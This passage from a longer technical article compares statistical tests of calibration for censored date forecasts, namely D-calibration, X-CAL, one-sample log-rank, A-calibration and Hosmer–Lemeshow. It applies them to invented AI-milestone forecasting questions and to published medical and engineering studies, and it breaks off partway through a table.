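If the forecasts are correct and the evaluator knows every date, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is K − 1. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Haider and colleagues use ten bins, mainly to match an older calibration test, and call a model D-calibrated if p is above 0.05.

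A high p-value means that the data did not contradict the forecasts, which can happen because the forecasts are good or because there are too few data to reveal a problem. They therefore go too far in also concluding that "a patient should believe the prediction from the survival curve" whenever p is above 0.05.

### Sharing out an unresolved question

An unresolved question can't be put in a single bin because its U is unknown, but if the forecast is correct, U is equally likely to be anywhere between V and 1. Haider and colleagues therefore give the question a total weight of 1 and spread it evenly over that range. With ten bins and a V of 0.75, the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 receives 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and the two bins above it receive 0.4 each.

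The table applies the rule to the ten invented questions, with five bins.

| Question | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (resolved) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (V = 0.08) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 (V = 0.15) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 7 (V = 0.20) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 (V = 0.30) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
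| 9 (V = 0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 (V = 0.60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.19 | 2.85 | 1.26 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Expected | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The statistic is 0.67. With four degrees of freedom, that gives a p-value of 0.955, so the forecasts pass easily. (The chi-squared approximation is rough here. A common rule of thumb asks for an expected count of at least five in each bin.)

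No event has a transformed date above 0.4, so the counts in the top three bins come entirely from the spreading rule. The two highest bins must have equal counts in this dataset, regardless of when the events happen, because no V is above 0.60.

The rule also pulls the lower part of the scale towards the diagonal. The totals put 50 percent of events below 0.4, compared with 40 percent if the forecasts were correct and 58 percent in the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Both methods reassign the weight of questions that drop out. Kaplan–Meier gives it to the questions still under observation, so later events determine where it goes. D-calibration distributes it once, assuming that the forecasts are right. If the evaluator repeatedly used the new totals to redistribute the unresolved questions, with ever finer bins, the result would converge on the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the last cut-off.

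Chen describes a simpler rule that shares a censored case equally among whole bins, beginning with the one that contains its cut-off. This gives the first bin too much weight. If every V is 0.5 and there are five bins, a perfect forecaster would average 27 percent of the total in the middle bin instead of 20 percent, and would fail the test with enough questions. Haider and colleagues avoid this by giving the first bin a share in proportion to how much of it lies above the cut-off.

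*On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that spreading weight up to 1 also assumes that the event will eventually happen.

### The counts are right on average but vary too little

Haider and colleagues prove that their rule leaves the expected count in each bin unchanged if the forecasts are correct and censoring is independent. They start with a bin from a to b and a question with cut-off V.

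- If V is above b, the question adds 1 to the bin when U falls inside it, which has probability b − a.
- If V is below a, the question stays unresolved with probability 1 − V and then adds (b − a)/(1 − V). The average is again b − a.
- If V lies inside the bin, the event happens between a and V with probability V − a. Otherwise the question stays unresolved with probability 1 − V and adds (b − V)/(1 − V). The average is (V − a) + (b − V), which is b − a.

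But the chi-squared distribution also depends on how much the counts vary across datasets, and spreading reduces that variation. Suppose V is 0.5 and consider the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. If the evaluator knew the date, the question would add 1 to the bin with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, giving a variance of 0.09. With spreading, the question adds 0.2 if it is unresolved and 0 if it is resolved, each with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.1, but the variance is only 0.01.

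When every V is 0.5 and there are ten bins, the top five bins always have equal counts, so they act as a single bin that holds all the unresolved questions. X² then equals Pearson's statistic for six bins, five with probability 0.1 and one with probability 0.5. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and a mean of 5, but the standard test compares it with one that has nine degrees of freedom and a mean of 9. As a result, a perfect forecaster would fail a 5 percent test about one time in 200 instead of one time in 20.

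The invented questions have even shorter follow-up. With their ten cut-offs, correct forecasts would produce an average X² of about 1.6 instead of 4. The observed value of 0.67 is still unremarkable, but the p-value is high in large part because it was calculated from the wrong reference distribution.

A test that rarely rejects good forecasters might sound harmless. However, the same spreading hides the errors of bad ones.

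### Ten even-odds questions and no events

If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 50 percent chance of happening by the evaluation date, the probability that none happens by then is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. So if none had happened, an evaluator would have good reason to think that the forecaster expects events too early.

D-calibration finds much weaker evidence. Each question has a V of 0.5, so the rule spreads all ten evenly from 0.5 to 1.

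| Number of bins | Counts | X² | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | five bins with 0, five with 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.35 |

With ten bins, the number Haider and colleagues use, the forecaster passes comfortably. It would take 17 such questions with no events to bring p below 0.05, and the probability of that is 1 in 131,072 if the forecasts are correct. With five bins, it would take 12 questions.

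The two-bin version works because its boundary equals V for every question, so the evaluator knows which bin each question belongs in without filling in any values. Real questions rarely have the same V, and an evaluator who picks the boundary after seeing the data can choose one that makes the test reject.

Evaluators of forecasting questions can correct the reference distribution because they know V for every question from the common evaluation date. They can repeatedly draw uniform values of U, censor each at its own V and recompute X², then count how often it exceeds the observed value. In the ten-bin case, the large-sample p-value would fall from 0.35 to about 0.08, still far above 1 in 1,024, because the test is also sensitive to uneven spacing among the lowest five bins, where nothing has happened.

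Adding new questions makes the problem worse. A question that opened today has a V of 0 and adds equal weight to every bin. Haider and colleagues warn that a large group of patients censored at time 0 can make the bins look uniform whatever happens to the other patients. If a platform adds 90 brand-new questions to the ten above, the five-bin counts become 18, 18, 20, 22 and 22. X² falls from 8 to 0.8 and p rises from 0.09 to 0.94, even though the new questions contain no information about the forecaster's calibration.

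### Results on real data

In the original study, a single average curve, the Kaplan–Meier curve, passed on all eight medical datasets with p = 1.000 every time. If the test worked properly, correct forecasts would produce a p-value that rounds to 1.000 about once in 2,000 tests. Haider and colleagues attribute the high values partly to censoring, which smooths the bins. The way they divided the patients probably contributed too. They split them into five groups with roughly the same mix of survival and censoring times, then tested each model on patients it had not been fitted to. A curve fitted to four of the groups would therefore match the fifth unusually well.

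The results for individual patients' curves also suggest that the test loses power under censoring. The glioma and breast cancer datasets are nearly the same size, with 1,105 and 1,095 patients. About 44 percent of the glioma patients were censored, leaving about 615 deaths, and three of the five individualised models failed the test. In the breast cancer data, 86 percent were censored, leaving about 151 deaths, and all five models passed with p-values of at least 0.757. The models may have been better calibrated for breast cancer, although one of them, a random survival forest, failed one-time-point calibration on the same breast cancer patients at all five times checked.

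*Interpretable machine learning for high-dimensional trajectories of aging health* also reports p = 1.0 for both its own mortality model and a standard Cox model, with X² values of 1.3 and 2.1 over ten bins, and describes both as calibrated. If every date were known, correct forecasts would give an X² of 2.1 or lower in only about one test in a hundred. Fits this close are a reason to check how the statistic was computed before attributing them to the models.

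The broadest evidence comes from *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten methods across 49 datasets. For three of the methods, it reports how often D-calibration rejected them on datasets with low and high censoring.

| Rejection rate where | CoxNet | DeepSurv | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 40% of cases were censored | 24.6% | 27.7% | 33.8% |
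| at least 80% of cases were censored | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |

CoxNet is a regularised version of the classical Cox model, and the other two are neural networks. Dening and colleagues blame a "smearing effect", in which the spreading rule smooths the distribution, and warn that passing the test on heavily censored data does not prove calibration.

These rejection rates do not isolate the effect of censoring, because the datasets also differ in field (medicine, engineering, finance and others), number of cases (26 to 100,000) and number of features (3 to 15,500), among other things. Models might actually be better calibrated on the heavily censored datasets. Dening and colleagues partly address this with a regression that accounts for sample size, number of features and length of follow-up, in which heavier censoring was still associated with better scores on X-CAL, a continuous version of D-calibration.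 The invented examples also suggest that censoring itself improves the results, since only what the evaluator can see changes in them.

Sets of long-range AI questions are mostly heavily censored and tend to be small, so an evaluator should expect almost any forecasts to pass the test. Dening and colleagues note that their finding matches a flaw that Simonsen and Waagepetersen had already identified in their 2025 paper *A-calibration*, which proposes a test without the spreading rule.

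With thousands of dated events, D-calibration has the opposite problem and can reject a model over small deviations. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) refitted a published model of hard-drive failure to about 17,800 drives, of which roughly 5,000 had failed. The test rejected calibration with a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶, although the worst bin was only 2.79 percentage points from its expected 10 percent.

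That p-value corresponds to an X² of about 660. With a hundredth as many drives and the same share in each bin, X² would be 6.6 and p about 0.68, so the test would no longer reject calibration even though the errors would be the same size.

A small error on the D-calibration scale can still matter to people who use the forecasts. In the hard-drive data, the model predicted that 3.1 percent of drives would fail within twelve months, and 4.3 percent did. A company that ordered spare drives based on the forecast would have been short more than a quarter of the drives it needed. An evaluator therefore needs to look at the bins, or at probabilities for particular dates, as well as the p-value.

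### X-CAL, a score without a verdict

One way to avoid the p-value is to report the size of the errors. *X-CAL* starts from the sum of squared differences between the share of cases in each bin and the width of the bin:

R = Σ (Nₖ/n − 1/K)².

The score is Pearson's statistic divided by Kn, and lower is better. It uses the same spreading rule as before for censored cases. The ten invented questions score 0.013 with five bins, and the ten even-odds questions score 0.16.

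X-CAL was designed for training models as well as checking them. Ordinary bins are a problem for training, because a small change in a forecast usually leaves every case in the same bin, so the score gives the model no direction in which to improve. X-CAL replaces the sharp edges with a smooth function that is close to 1 inside a bin and close to 0 outside. For a bin from a to b, the membership of a value u is

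1 / (1 + exp(−γ(u − a)(b − u))),

where γ controls the sharpness of the edges. With the value used in the paper, γ = 10,000, and a bin from 0.2 to 0.4, a value of 0.201 has a membership of about 0.88 and a value of 0.199 has about 0.12. If a bin is too full, training pushes values in its lower half down and values in its upper half up, towards the neighbouring bins. The modeller adds this penalty to the usual measure of fit and chooses how much weight to give it.

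Strictly, X-CAL is the version used in training, which averages the smoothed score over small batches of cases. This average is at least as large as the smoothed score for the full data, because random variation within each batch adds to the squared errors. The paper's reported results use exact bins rather than smoothed ones.

The score depends on the number of questions and how many are unresolved, so it is not an absolute measure of calibration, even without a p-value. When every date is known, a perfect forecaster scores (1 − 1/K)/n on average, which is 0.08 for ten questions in five bins and 0.008 for a hundred. The invented forecasts score 0.013 on ten questions, but this is not evidence of better calibration, because six of the questions are unresolved and the spreading rule has smoothed them.

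The score also depends on the length of follow-up. Suppose none of a forecaster's events ever happens. The five-bin score is about 0.01 if the evaluator checks when every V is 0.1, and 0.16 if the evaluator waits until every V is 0.5. The forecasts and their errors are the same in both cases, but more of the error is visible at the later check. Under a threshold such as "0.02 or below is calibrated", the same forecaster would pass at the first date and fail at the second.

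Comparing models on one dataset removes much of this difficulty, because they are all tested on the same events, evaluation dates and number of cases. Dening and colleagues therefore recommend X-CAL for ranking models on a dataset but not for certifying that any of them is calibrated. Their own results show how useful such comparisons can be. When they tuned XGBoost, a tree-based method, to minimise squared error in its predicted probabilities instead of to rank cases correctly, its X-CAL score fell by about 92 percent and its ranking accuracy barely changed. DeepHit's score fell by about half.

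Even on one dataset, the comparison is not completely fair, because V depends on the forecast as well as on the evaluation date. If a forecaster puts nearly all the probability in the distant future, V is near 0, and the spreading rule makes the unresolved questions look almost perfectly calibrated. Only events that do happen count against such a forecaster. If only one or two have happened, a low score may be due more to predicting late dates than to forecasting well.

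The binned test also ignores the order of the bins. Suppose one forecaster's five bins hold 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 percent of events, and another's hold 30, 10, 20, 30 and 10. Both score 0.04, although the first forecaster clearly expects events too late and the second shows no consistent direction. Qi and colleagues use a cumulative version that compares the share of values below each bin edge with the edge itself, which makes the first forecaster's error five times the second's. The cumulative version is more informative for AI milestones, where people mainly want to know whether forecasts run early or late.

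### Why an uninformative forecast can pass

D-calibration pools all the questions before testing for uniformity, so a forecaster who knows only the overall distribution of event dates can pass, as with the pooled Kaplan–Meier curve. The spreading rule does not prevent this.

For example, suppose that half of a set of events are bound to happen within five years and the other half between five and ten years from now, with dates spread evenly in each half. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart gives every question the same even spread over ten years. The quick events have values of U between 0 and 0.5 and the slow ones between 0.5 and 1, so together they fill every bin equally. If the evaluator checks after five years, the quick events have happened and the slow ones are unresolved, with a V of 0.5. The spreading rule then distributes the slow events evenly between 0.5 and 1, which matches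 the distribution their U values will have. The forecaster therefore passes the test even though the forecast was wrong for every question.

Passing the test with a single curve for every case is easier in a hospital than on a forecasting platform. The Kaplan–Meier model in the original study was fitted to data from hundreds of similar patients, many of whom had already died. A forecaster of AI milestones has no comparable set of past events for estimating the overall distribution, so a single broad curve for every question could easily be too early or too late. With enough resolved questions, such a curve would fail the D-calibration test.

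Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, shows that the test can miss forecasts assigned to the wrong cases. As a control, Ghawami shuffled a model's predicted survival curves among breast cancer patients, so that patients received one another's forecasts. The shuffled predictions passed D-calibration with a p-value of 0.80. One-time-point calibration, which checks whether patients with higher predicted risks die more often, rejected them with a p-value of 0.0001.

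Ghawami blames the coarseness of the curves. Each had only four or five distinct survival probabilities, whereas D-calibration assumes continuous distributions. Transformed dates from such curves can take only a few values, unless the evaluator interpolates between them. But coarseness may not be the whole explanation. About 85 percent of the patients in the study were censored, and each test group had only about 30 deaths, so most of the weight in the bins came from the spreading rule. Shuffling also leaves the overall mix of forecasts unchanged, so the transformed dates stay close to uniform if the curves differ only modestly between patients. If the curves differ a lot, as with the swapped one-year and ten-year forecasts described earlier, shuffling produces a surplus of values near 0 and 1, which D-calibration can detect given enough observed events.

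## Tests that do not fill in the missing dates

D-calibration estimates where each unresolved question will end up by assuming that the forecasts are right. Several older tests do without this estimate. They compare the number of events that happened with the number the forecasts implied for the time each question was under observation. An unresolved question contributes only its V, which is all the evaluator knows about it.

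### Expected events for one question

Adding up the forecast's hazard over the whole time observed gives the expected number of events. On the transformed scale the hazard has a simple form. If the forecast is correct, U is uniform, so an event that has not happened by u is equally likely to fall anywhere in the remaining stretch of length 1 − u, and the hazard at u is 1/(1 − u). Observation runs from 0 to x, where x is U for a resolved question and V for an unresolved one. The expected number is therefore

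∫₀ˣ du/(1 − u) = −ln(1 − x).

This is the forecast's cumulative hazard, which appeared earlier as the Cox–Snell residual. Question 2, which resolved at 0.10, contributes 0.105 expected events, and Question 10, which is unresolved at 0.60, contributes 0.916.

The contribution passes 1 once x is above 0.63, which looks odd for an event that can happen only once. But the number is meant to be right on average. A question that resolves early contributes little and one that resolves late contributes a lot. For a correct forecast with cut-off V, the average contribution is

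∫₀ⱽ −ln(1 − u) du + (1 − V) × (−ln(1 − V)) = V,

and V is also the probability that the event happens by the evaluation date. Events seen minus events expected therefore averages zero, whatever the cut-off.

Adding up the probabilities x instead of the hazards makes the expected number of events too small, as Brentnall and Cuzick (2020) show in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*. For the ten invented questions, adding the probabilities gives 2.49 events, while adding the hazards gives 3.17. The error is larger when more events have happened. If all ten had resolved and the forecasts were correct, the ten values of U would add up to about 5, even though ten events had happened. Brentnall and Cuzick give the example of a mortality model applied to a group of babies for 200 years. Every baby dies, but the sum of their risks up to their ages at death is less than the number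 of babies.

With a common evaluation date, it is legitimate to add up V for every question, resolved or not. The total for the ten questions is 3.23, and if the forecasts were correct, four or more events would happen about 41 percent of the time. However, this comparison ignores when the events happened. Under almost any mortality model, all the babies die within 200 years, so a count of deaths could not show that a model's death rate was far too high. The summed hazard could, because it would be much larger than the number of babies. The same applies to old forecasts whose V is close to 1.

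### The one-sample log-rank test

The four resolved questions contribute 0.83 expected events and the six unresolved ones contribute 2.34, which makes 3.17. Four events happened. The one-sample log-rank test divides the difference by the square root of the expected number:

z = (4 − 3.17) / √3.17 = 0.47.

If the forecasts are correct, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a z of 0.47 is unremarkable. In each short stretch of time, a question has a small probability p of producing an event, and the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is close to p. Adding up these variances gives the expected number of events, so its square root is the right scale.

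Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2022), in *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests*, trace the test to a 1975 paper by Norman Breslow. Cancer researchers use it to compare patients with a reference survival curve in trials that have no control group. These trials usually use one curve for all patients, but the sum works just as well when each forecasting question has its own curve.

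Brentnall and Cuzick suggest treating the number of events as a Poisson variable whose mean is the expected number, which gives an interval for the ratio of observed to expected events. In the example, the ratio is 1.26 with a 95 percent interval of 0.34 to 3.2, so events could be arriving at anywhere from about a third of the forecast rate to about three times that rate.

The method does much better than D-calibration on the ten even-odds questions with no events. Each question contributes −ln 0.5, or 0.693, expected events, so the forecasts implied 6.93 events and none happened. The Poisson probability of that is exp(−6.93), or 1 in 1,024, whereas D-calibration with ten bins gave a p-value of 0.35. The Poisson result matches the direct calculation because exp(−6.93) is the product of the ten probabilities that an event does not happen. Adding 90 questions that opened today would not change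 the result, because their V is 0 and they add no expected events.

The normal approximation is less accurate here. It gives z = −2.63 and a one-sided p-value of 0.004, about four times too large. Danzer, Faldum and Schmidt (2021), in *On Variance Estimation for the One-Sample Log-Rank Test*, explain that the denominator can use the expected number, the number seen or a mixture of the two. These choices agree in large samples and differ in small ones. In simulations of a one-sided test for too few events, which should have rejected correct curves 2.5 percent of the time, the expected number gave rates between 1.6 and 2.4 percent and the number seen gave rates between 2.8 and 5.2 percent. (With no events at all, the number seen would put zero in the denominator.)

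The bias reverses when there are too many events. In a simulated liver disease trial with 113 patients, the version with the expected number rejected correct curves 5.0 percent of the time, 1.9 percent for too few events and 3.1 percent for too many. An evaluator who finds that AI milestones are arriving ahead of the forecasts should therefore be wary of a z that barely passes the threshold. A half-and-half mixture reduces the problem. With only a handful of questions, simulating the distribution of z is safer, in the same way as for D-calibration.

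The test treats the forecast curve as fixed, which is appropriate when a forecaster wrote the curve down in advance, since the aim is to check that curve. If an analyst instead fits the curve to past events to test whether the pace has changed, the fitted curve has errors of its own that the test ignores. When the old and new groups were the same size, Danzer, Feld and colleagues found that a nominal 5 percent test rejected 14 to 17 percent of the time although nothing had changed. They recommend an old group at least twelve times as large as the new one, which few collections of past AI milestones could supply. *Correcting for sampling variability in maximum likelihood-based one-sample log-rank tests* (Danzer and Schmidt, 2025) adds the missing variance to the denominator. In its example, a trial in children with neuroblastoma, the correction moved z from −2.91 to −2.25.

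### Counting events in intervals

The total number of observed events can match the expected total even if the events fall in the wrong parts of the transformed scale. Comparing observed and expected counts separately within intervals of that scale can reveal this. Each question adds to an interval's expected count only for the part of the interval in which the question was under observation.

Take a boundary at 0.2. Question 1 left observation at 0.04, so it contributes 0.041 below the boundary and nothing above. Question 10 contributes −ln 0.8, or 0.223, below the boundary and the other 0.693 above. Over all ten questions, the forecasts implied 1.73 events below 0.2 and 1.43 above it, and two happened in each. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected number and adding gives

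(2 − 1.73)²/1.73 + (2 − 1.43)²/1.43 = 0.26.

The sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the forecasts are correct, and the p-value is 0.88.

With two intervals, Pearson's ordinary test would have only one degree of freedom, because its counts must add up to the number of cases and a surplus in one interval therefore means a deficit in the other. Here the number of events seen need not equal the number expected. Akritas (1988), in *Pearson-type goodness-of-fit tests*, proved that a test of this kind has as many degrees of freedom as intervals, and noted that the extra degree of freedom makes it possible to test with a single interval. With one interval the statistic is (4 − 3.17)²/3.17, the square of the log-rank z.

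### A-calibration

A-calibration, which Simonsen and Waagepetersen introduced in October 2025, is Akritas's test applied to transformed dates. Akritas started from the number of events that should happen under observation in an interval, or cell. That number depends on how the cut-offs are distributed, which a medical researcher usually does not know. But if events and cut-offs are independent, the chance that a case is still under observation at t is the chance that its event is later than t multiplied by the chance that its cut-off is later than t. The forecasts supply the event part and the data supply the product, so dividing one by the other gives the cut-off part. On the transformed scale, the expected number in cell Iₖ becomes

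Eₖ = n ∫ (1 − Ĥ(t)) / (1 − t) dt, taken over Iₖ,

where Ĥ(t) is the share of the n cases whose x is at most t. Since n(1 − Ĥ(t)) is the number still under observation at t and 1/(1 − t) is the hazard, this is the same summed hazard as before.

The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to the largest x in the data into K cells and sums (Nₖ − Eₖ)²/Eₖ over them, where Nₖ is the number of resolved questions in cell k. The evaluator then compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. For the ten invented questions, the scale ends at 0.60, and dividing it into five cells gives the following counts.

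| Cell | Events seen | Events expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.12 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 0.12–0.24 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.24–0.36 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.36–0.48 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.48–0.60 | 0 | 0.26 |

The test statistic is 1.63, with a p-value of 0.90. D-calibration gave a p-value of 0.955 on the same questions. The two tests agree, but neither p-value is reliable because the expected counts are so small. This test uses nothing above 0.60, whereas D-calibration filled two whole bins in that range with invented dates.

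The test assumes that the cut-off gives no information about the event date beyond what the forecaster already took into account. Suppose a platform added its hardest questions last, and these have the latest events and the shortest follow-up. Event dates and cut-offs are then related on the original time scale. But if the forecasts allow correctly for difficulty, U is uniform for hard and easy questions alike, so it is unrelated to V. The cut-offs can follow any distribution, but the theory assumes that the cases are independent draws from a common population.

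Ending the cells at the largest observed x is a practical fix that Akritas's theory does not cover. Simonsen and Waagepetersen acknowledge this and rely on their simulations, in which it worked well. The fix matters for forecasting because the top of the scale is nearly always unobserved when all forecasts are evaluated on the same date. An evaluator who knows every V could instead set the cells before looking at the outcomes, but a cell might then have no expected events.

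### How A-calibration compares with D-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen simulated patients who each had a constant hazard that depended on four characteristics. They tested models that assumed the wrong shape for the survival distribution, gave the characteristics the wrong weight, or omitted a characteristic. Between 0 and 50 percent of patients were censored. In some runs the censoring times followed an exponential distribution, in others a uniform one, and in others some patients left at time 0 and the rest stayed until they died. Every test used ten intervals and either 100 or 1,000 patients, with 20,000 repetitions.

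When the model was correct, A-calibration's rejection rate approached the intended 5 percent as the number of cases grew. With 1,000 cases, 20 percent of them censored at exponentially distributed times, D-calibration rejected the correct model only 1.7 percent of the time (the paper also gives this figure as 1.3 percent). A test that rejects correct models less often will usually reject wrong ones less often too, so Simonsen and Waagepetersen lowered A-calibration's threshold until the two false-rejection rates matched. A-calibration still detected errors in the shape parameter more often than D-calibration did. With 1,000 cases and a shape parameter 20 percent too low, it detected the error nearly 100 percent of the time, even when half the cases were censored.

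With no censoring and the wrong weights on the characteristics, the two tests had similar power, and D-calibration was occasionally ahead. D-calibration also had slightly more power in one comparison with 100 cases and little censoring. The paper's abstract, which reports "similar or superior power" in all cases, therefore slightly overstates the results. The simulations also include no more than 50 percent censoring and no fewer than 100 cases, while sets of AI questions are often smaller and mostly unresolved.

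Simonsen and Waagepetersen then compared the tests on 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, 57 percent of them censored. They split the patients at random 5,000 times, each time fitting three models to 70 percent of the patients and testing the models on the rest.

| Average p-value | Age only | All characteristics | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-calibration | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.336 |
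| D-calibration | 0.341 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

The age-only model was also poor by other measures. Its calibration slope at five years was 0.59 (1 is ideal), so its predictions were too extreme. A-calibration would reject it, while D-calibration would accept all three models. A valid test of a correct model produces p-values that average 0.5, so D-calibration's 0.702 for the random survival forest again suggests that the spreading rule made the fit look better than it was.

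Because real models are never exactly right, Simonsen and Waagepetersen suggest that anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer reject a model only when the p-value is below 1 percent. They also warn against comparing p-values between datasets that differ in size or censoring.

### Errors that a total misses

The log-rank total is the most powerful test when every hazard is wrong by the same factor, for example when events arrive at 1.5 times the forecast rate throughout. It does badly when the forecasts are too narrow or too wide. Suppose the forecasts are too narrow, and 30 events fall below 0.2 and 10 above, when correct forecasts would have produced 20 on each side. The total is the expected 40, so z is 0. A test that counts the two intervals separately gives a statistic of 10 and a p-value of 0.007.

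In *A maximum-mean-discrepancy goodness-of-fit test for censored data*, Fernández and Gretton (2018) measured how large the difference can be. The tested curve always had a constant hazard of 1, while the true dates followed Weibull distributions, whose shape parameter controls how closely the dates bunch together. At shapes of 1.5 and 3, the dates bunch more than the curve predicts, so the curve is too wide. At 0.5, they pile up at both extremes, so it is too narrow. The table shows how often each test rejected the wrong curve at the 5 percent level across 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 200 cases and 30 percent censored.

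| True shape | Log-rank total | Akritas, four cells | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

When the shape parameter was 3, the log-rank test rejected a badly wrong curve less often than it would reject a correct one. When dates bunch together, the test's total varies less between datasets than the test assumes, so it is rarely far enough from its expected value to cause a rejection.

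A few late events can also weigh heavily in the total. A question still unresolved when its forecast probability reaches 99 percent adds 4.6 expected events, more than all ten invented questions combined. One overconfident forecast can therefore offset several events that came early. An evaluator should look at the individual contributions before interpreting the sum.

Using more intervals can weaken the test, as the ten even-odds questions show. If no events happen, each cell contributes its expected number of events to Akritas's statistic, so the statistic is 6.93 however many cells there are. Adding cells only increases the degrees of freedom, so the same statistic gives a larger p-value.

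| Number of cells | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 0.73 |

With ten cells, A-calibration does worse on these questions than D-calibration, whose p-value was 0.35. A-calibration's p-value would fall below 0.05 only with 27 even-odds questions without an event, compared with 17 for D-calibration. A-calibration's advantage in the published simulations therefore does not hold for every small set of forecasts. An evaluator with few questions is better off using the total, or at most two or three cells chosen before looking at the data.

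Small samples also make Akritas's test reject correct forecasts too often. Fernández and Gretton found that, with 30 cases and four cells, its false-rejection rate was 8.7 percent under 30 percent censoring and 10.2 percent under 50 percent censoring, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 200 cases, the rates were 5.7 and 5.5 percent. The false-rejection rate for the log-rank total stayed below 6 percent even with 30 cases.

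Neither the total nor the intervals can detect errors that cancel between subjects, as in the example of mathematics and robotics. With 100 questions in each field, all with a V of 0.5, on average 75 mathematical events would happen where the forecasts implied 37.5, and 25 robotics events where they implied 62.5. The observed and expected totals are both 100, and the pooled counts also match in every interval. Comparing observed and expected events within each field shows that mathematical events are happening at twice the forecast rate. This check uses only one number per field, so it works with fewer questions than separate Kaplan–Meier curves need.

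### Tests without intervals

The result of every interval test, including A-calibration, depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries. Simonsen and Waagepetersen propose adapting tests that need no intervals, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to transformed dates. *GofCens* (Langohr, Besalú and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that already provides censored-data versions of three such tests: Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling. For transformed dates, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the Kaplan–Meier estimate and the diagonal, which is 0.23 in the invented example. Cramér–von Mises averages the squared gaps along the scale, and Anderson–Darling does the same with more weight near the ends. *Chi-Square Goodness-if-Fit Tests for Randomly Censored Data* (Habib and Thomas, 1986) keeps the intervals but bases its counts on the Kaplan–Meier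 curve.

The kernel test of Fernández and Gretton measures how far the distribution of transformed dates is from uniform by comparing how close pairs of points tend to be. It detects patterns that average out within wide cells. When the true hazard rose and fell quickly around the forecast hazard, the kernel test rejected the forecast in about 90 percent of datasets of 200 cases. Akritas's test with four cells rejected it in 32 percent, and the log-rank total rejected it in 5 percent.

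Unlike the other tests in this section, the kernel test fills in the missing dates, spreading each unresolved case evenly between V and 1 as D-calibration does. Yet with 30 cases its false-rejection rates were between 4.5 and 6.6 percent, close to the intended 5, because Fernández and Gretton estimate the threshold from the data instead of taking it from a chi-squared table. They repeatedly multiply each case's contribution by random weights and record how large the statistic becomes by chance.

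## Calibration at one time point

A-calibration and the log-rank test use each forecast's whole curve up to the evaluation date. A simpler check, which Haider and colleagues call 1-calibration, uses only each curve's probability that the event happens by a chosen time, and compares it with what had happened by then. This ignores the exact dates, but it tests the probabilities that someone planning for a particular deadline would use.

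### Groups of similar forecasts

The evaluator picks a time t* and computes p = F(t*) for every question. Few questions share exactly the same p, so the evaluator sorts them by p and divides them into groups, usually ten of equal size. If the five questions in one group have probabilities that average 0.40, two of the five events should happen by t*. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic adds up the squared differences:

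HL = Σ (Oⱼ − nⱼp̄ⱼ)² / (nⱼp̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)),

where nⱼ is the number of questions in group j, p̄ⱼ is their average probability and Oⱼ is the number of events that happened by t*.

The denominator is the variance the count would have if every question in the group had probability p̄ⱼ. Guffey (2012), in *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test*, points out that this is never smaller than the sum of p(1 − p) over the individual questions, which is the true variance if the forecasts are correct. The two are close when the probabilities within a group are similar. An evaluator who has the individual probabilities can use the sum instead.

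Grouping forecasts by their predicted probability reveals errors that cancel in the total. For example, if half the events are given 20 percent and happen 40 percent of the time, and the other half are given 80 percent and happen 60 percent of the time, the predicted total is right but both groups of forecasts are too extreme.

### A fixed horizon or a calendar date

For date forecasts, t* can be a fixed length of time after each forecast, such as two years. The evaluator then uses only forecasts that are at least two years old on the evaluation date, because the two-year outcome is known for all of them. This selection does not bias the result as long as a forecast's age is unrelated to its outcome. The evaluator must also leave out more recent forecasts whose questions have already resolved, because keeping them while dropping unresolved ones of the same age would bring back the surprisingly-early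 bias.

In the invented data, the event in question 2 happened 1.18 years after the forecast. At a one-year horizon, its probability is 0.085 and its outcome is no, even though the question has since resolved. At a two-year horizon, its probability is 0.16 and its outcome is yes. The forecast for question 8 was made in January 2026, which is too recent for either horizon.

Alternatively, t* can be one calendar date for all questions. The simplest choice is the evaluation date. Each question's probability is then its V, and every outcome is known, even for forecasts made last month, so all ten invented questions can be used.

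| Group | Questions | Events expected | Standard deviation | Events seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V below 0.35 | 6 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 2 |
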